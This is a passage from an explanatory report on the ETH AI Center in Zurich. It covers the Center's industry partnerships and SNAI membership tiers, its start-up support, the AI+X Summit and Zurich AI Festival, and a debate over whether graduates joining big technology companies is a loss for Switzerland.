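The Center gives companies contact with researchers, a place at its events and a chance to meet future employees. In return it gets money, data and practical problems to work on. It now runs these partnerships through SNAI, the joint institute with EPFL. Krause says that a large share of the Center's graduates join big technology companies, but nobody has published figures on how many do or which countries they work in.

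### The first partners

More than 20 companies became partners in the Center's early days, according to an undated article by Greater Zurich Area, probably from late 2021 or 2022. The consulting firm Ernst & Young (EY) was one of the first. Others were the German online fashion retailer Zalando, a bank from Liechtenstein, an American maker of fitness equipment, a Swiss law firm and several start-ups.

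A company signed an agreement, came to a first meeting to look for projects, and then joined workshops, events and an online chat group. Klaus Fuchs, then director of industry collaborations, accepted only companies that "themselves want to conduct research and understand the scientific community".

Partner companies gained access to AI specialists and gave different things in return. Contovista, a financial technology firm that belongs to the Swiss payment card company Viseca, supplied anonymised data. Researchers need real data to develop AI for banks and shops, but companies hesitate to share it. Fuchs said companies greatly value reliability, which a university center could offer.

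The Center and companies worked together more closely through publicly funded research projects. Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, funds joint projects between companies and universities, and four of these with the Center's partners began in 2021. One of these projects could last four years, long enough for a doctorate. Greater Zurich Area did not report their subjects or results.

Other partners were more interested in recruiting. In April 2024, Alexander Thamm (2024), a German data and AI consultancy, announced a partnership through its Swiss subsidiary. It promised to take part in talks, fellowship symposiums, matchmaking events and the Center's yearly conference. It also offered ETH graduates internships, jobs, and joint master's and doctoral theses. Almost all of these activities help a consultancy recruit. The firm also said it wanted to use the Center's reputation and network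 to establish itself quickly in Switzerland.

### Three levels of partnership today

Companies can now deal with both federal universities through a single program. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Industry Partnerships* describes three levels.

Small and medium-sized firms can join the SME Circle. Members get teaching materials, news from AI research and help with free models such as Apertus. They also meet online and at two conferences, the AI+X Summit in Zurich and its EPFL counterpart, the Applied Machine Learning Days.

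Membership is for companies that see AI as a priority for their future business. A member gets one contact person for both universities, a presence at the two conferences, publicity, and "AI Talent & Innovation opportunities" through challenges and projects.

Strategic partners sign up for several years. On top of membership, they donate to fellowship programs and pay into a "research wallet". They coordinate this budget with the universities and can use it to support the Swiss AI Initiative. The institute does not publish prices for membership or strategic partnership.

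Swisscom is a strategic partner. Google, the private bank Julius Baer and the watchmaker Audemars Piguet are members, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI Faster, Further, Together*. Sony's agreement is with EPFL alone. The list is much shorter than the Center's early one. The institute may prefer fewer and larger partners, though EPFL's page may also leave out companies that deal only with Zurich.

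Swisscom wanted closer contact with research on large generative models and supercomputing, and offered its own AI platform and knowledge of data in return, according to TelecomTV's *Swisscom is committed to trustworthy AI development in Switzerland*, a reprint of the company's statement. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funded Swiss AI research before Google became a member. The collaboration covers how people interact with AI, how generative models are tested, language, and weather and climate.

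The Center does much of the selling for the institute. In November 2025 Rieckhoff, a member of the Center's industry team, advertised the institute's program on Open-i, a Swiss innovation platform, in *SNAI Membership & Partnerships* (2025). In April 2026 the Center looked for someone to run its partnerships and "drive revenue growth" for both the Center and the institute. In *Industry Partnership Lead* (2026), the ETH AI Center mentions monthly, quarterly and yearly targets and asks for someone comfortable "closing a six-figure collaboration".

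The tone has changed since a few years earlier, when Fuchs wanted companies that already understood research. The new manager is also supposed to help companies become "AI-native organizations", which is closer to consulting. The Center has good reason to look for income, since the federal grant for the Swiss AI Initiative ends in 2028. But monthly revenue targets favor the companies that pay most, which won't always be the ones with the most interesting research problems.

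### Support for start-ups

The Center trains founders and brings them together, but most of the money for start-ups at ETH Zurich comes from elsewhere.

In 2021 the Center and the University of St. Gallen piloted Talent Kick, a program in which students from different subjects form founding teams and gain practical experience before they graduate. The Kick Foundation has since extended it nationwide, according to Innovation Park Zurich's *Talent Kick Graduation 2024* (2024).

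The Center and the ETH Entrepreneur Club, a student organisation, also created the Dandelion Entrepreneurship Award for professors who encourage talented people to start companies. Students, doctoral candidates and postdoctoral researchers make the nominations. Rewarding these professors is sensible because a doctoral student who wants to start a company needs a supervisor who will accept that.

The similarly named AI Startup Center has a different owner and is run by the foundation behind Technopark, a Zurich site for technology companies. It opened on 5 February 2025 with 20 start-ups as members and works closely with the ETH AI Center, according to Technopark Zürich's *The AI Startup Center has officially launched* (2025).

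ETH Zurich's general support is larger. Each year donors fund 150,000 francs and 18 months of coaching for each of 12 to 15 researchers, according to the ETH Board's *How the ETH start-up ecosystem works*. The grants total about 2 million francs a year. The university also helps founders with patents and licences.

Counts of new companies also cover the whole university, so they don't show how many founders the Center helped. Researchers founded 43 spin-offs in 2023, of which 12 had clear links to AI, according to *ETH spin-offs* (2024). The total was 37 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to *ETH Zurich sees record number of new companies*. But in 2025 ETH Zurich began to include companies that its members founded without using its research results, so the rise may come partly from this change.

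### The AI+X Summit

The Center held its first AI+X Summit on 15 October 2021, a year after opening, at StageOne, an event hall in Oerlikon. The ETH Entrepreneur Club held an event for founders the same day. More than 900 people from industry and research discussed uses of AI in areas such as retail, law, climate and art, according to Science|Business (2021), which reprinted ETH Zurich's account. Participants in one workshop concluded that once companies had the data and technology they needed, talent and leadership would decide how well the AI sector in Zurich and Switzerland developed.

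A year later the summit drew over 2,000 visitors, according to Greater Zurich Area (2022). By 2024 the Center was organising it with the University of Zurich and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), according to DIZH's *Review of the AI+X Summit 2024* (2024).

*UZH.ai at the AI+X Summit 2025* (2025), from the University of Zurich's AI hub, announced more than 150 speakers, 50 sessions and 55 exhibitors for the summit on 2 October 2025. The program ranged from criminal law for self-driving cars to cancer medicine and drone racing. ZHAW's *CAI co-organised AI+X Summit 2025* (2025) later put attendance at over 2,000. Visitors could remotely control the upper body of a humanoid robot, and a manufacturing workshop concluded that factories need small models and that language models are not the basis for everything.

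The sixth summit took place on 1 October 2026, again in Oerlikon. ZHAW expected around 2,000 participants, so the event has stayed about the same size since 2022.

Robots featured heavily, according to *Wie Menschen KI formen und KI die Gesellschaft prägt* (2026), a report in the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche. One robot arm poured water and alcohol-free beer. In the opening panel, researchers and people from robotics companies appeared on stage with their machines. Jorge Pena Queralta of ZHAW said that people can now teach robots almost anything, and that the remaining challenge is to make them safe and reliable. Other parts of the day covered the effects of AI on society, business and democracy. Ilic told the magazine that he wanted to bring professors, students, entrepreneurs and the public sector together in person.

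The summit is now the main event of the Zurich AI Festival, a week of conferences, workshops and art across the city. The first festival ran from 29 September to 4 October 2025, with 26 events at more than ten venues. The organisers expected over 5,500 participants, according to Greater Zurich Area (2025). The second ran from 28 September to 3 October 2026.

The Center presented the 2026 festival with Greater Zurich Area, the city and canton of Zurich, and the local tourist office, according to an event listing on allai.events (2026). The festival therefore promotes the region as well as research exchange, and Greater Zurich Area's description of Zurich as "Europe's AI capital" is advertising.

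### Events with Anthropic

The Center also has contact with the companies that build the most capable AI models. In 2025 it held an event with researchers from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and has an office in Zurich.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, is due to speak at ETH Zurich on 10 December 2026. The event is part of the university's lecture program, not the Center's. Kaplan is known for work on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power, data and parameters. According to ETH Zurich's *Global Lecture Series* (2026), he and Ana Klimovic, a member of SNAI's steering committee, will discuss what role universities should play in research on the most advanced AI and how to train the next generation of students.

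### Where the graduates go

American technology companies hire many of Switzerland's best AI experts, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), which summarises an October 2026 article in *NZZ am Sonntag*. The summary also says that Switzerland has the world's highest density of highly trained AI experts, thanks to ETH Zurich and EPFL.

Google gave the Center 500,000 francs in 2026, a little more than two doctoral fellows earn in three years. It also provided money and mentors for three doctoral researchers at ETH Zurich. The company recruits at hackathons and meetings of GDG on Campus Zurich, a student club in Google's worldwide developer network.

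Krause, the chair, told the newspaper that a large share of the Center's graduates move to big technology companies. He called this a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty, its ability to control the technology it depends on. He knows many of the graduates and has little reason to exaggerate the problem, but this is one person's impression, and the newspaper found no exact figures.

It is also unclear whom Krause counts as a graduate of the Center. If he meant the doctoral and postdoctoral fellows, probably no more than a few dozen have finished so far, and the first doctoral fellow graduated only in February 2025. The Center could find out where they all work by sending them a short survey. If he meant everyone who trains in its members' research groups, the number is far larger.

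Graduates who join big technology companies don't necessarily leave Switzerland, either. Netzwoche's introduction contrasts staying in Switzerland with being hired by American firms, but the article later explains that graduates join companies such as Google and IBM in their Swiss offices or in the United States. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich. Without separate figures for the two groups, nobody can say how many graduates leave the country.

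Some graduates found companies instead, though their number is also unknown. A founder may end up working for a foreign company too. Zalando bought Fision, an ETH spin-off that makes 3D models of bodies and clothes, in 2020, and the American fitness company Nautilus bought Vay, a spin-off that analyses people's movements, in 2021. Both buyers became partners of the Center. Founders who want to stay independent need investors, but Greater Zurich Area acknowledged after the 2025 festival that some founders in Zurich struggle to find local investors who understand hardware.

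Others stay in research. The Center has not published how many former fellows chose each path.

### Is it a loss for Switzerland?

*NZZ am Sonntag* calls the hiring a brain drain and argues that these people could instead develop Swiss AI technology and make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers. This applies even to someone who takes a job at Google in Zurich, because the company's management decides what to build and the company owns the result. A project like Apertus, which relies on a small team at universities, has to compete with such employers for the same people.

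Greater Zurich Area and the Center's early industry team saw foreign offices as a gain. Fuchs argued that companies will want to be physically present in Zurich as long as it has plenty to offer in AI. After buying Fision, Zalando planned a technology center in the city with more than a hundred specialists. Vay also kept working from Zurich after it was sold. On this view, the skills remain in the city, and employees can later change jobs, teach or start companies there. However, Greater Zurich Area is paid to attract such offices. The plan for Zalando's center is also several years old, so it is weak evidence of how many of those jobs exist today.

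Much of the disagreement is about what Switzerland wants. A graduate who works at a foreign company's Zurich office serves the aim of having skilled people, jobs and tax revenue in the city, but does less to help Switzerland control important technology. If that control is the aim, Krause's concern is justified. Only graduates who leave the country are a loss on both counts, and some of them came from abroad, because the Center recruits fellows internationally.

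The Center's position is awkward because its chair regrets that graduates go to big technology companies, while its partnership program offers companies access to talent and includes Google. One could argue that the companies would recruit at ETH Zurich anyway, and that through the program they at least pay something towards research. But 500,000 francs is a small sum for a company of Google's size, and a few good hires could easily be worth more.

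### What did the Center add?

Technology companies were coming to Zurich long before the Center opened in 2020. In an interview that Google (2023) published, its representative, Behzadi, called ETH one of the key reasons Google had chosen Switzerland as a research base 20 years earlier. Jennifer Wadsworth, who spoke for the Center, agreed that leading technology companies had been in the region for decades and credited ETH's reputation, especially in computer science.

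Fision's sale to Zalando also happened in the year the Center opened, so the Center can hardly have produced the company. The Center's influence on later arrivals is harder to judge. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its Zurich office is certainly newer than the Center, but the Center may not be why it opened there. A company looking for AI researchers in 2021 or later would have found ETH Zurich's graduates and the staff of Google's large office even without the Center.

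The Center has probably made it easier for companies to navigate the university. Before, a company interested in AI had to find the right professor among 16 departments. Now it has one contact person and a yearly event where it can meet many professors in a day. This matters most to smaller firms, which don't have Google's long-standing ties to ETH.

The Center's fellowships may also bring people to Zurich who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But the number of new fellows is small, at most 16 in 2026, compared with the about 1,500 junior researchers already in its members' groups.
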